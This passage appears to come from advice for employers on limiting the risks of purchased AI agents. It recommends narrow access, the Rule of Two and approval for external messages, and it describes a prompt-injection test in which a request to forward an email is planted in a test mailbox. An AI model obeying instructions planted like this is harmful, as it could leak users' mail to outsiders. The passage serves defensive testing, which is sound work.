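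An employer usually can't change how a purchased agent works, but it can decide what the agent connects to. It can grant narrow scopes, apply the Rule of Two to each agent and require approval for messages to people outside the company. Before buying, it can ask the maker how often attacks succeed when the attacker adapts, and over how many attempts. Before connecting a real account, it can also fill a test mailbox with invented messages and plant a request to forward one of them to another test address, to see whether the agent obeys.
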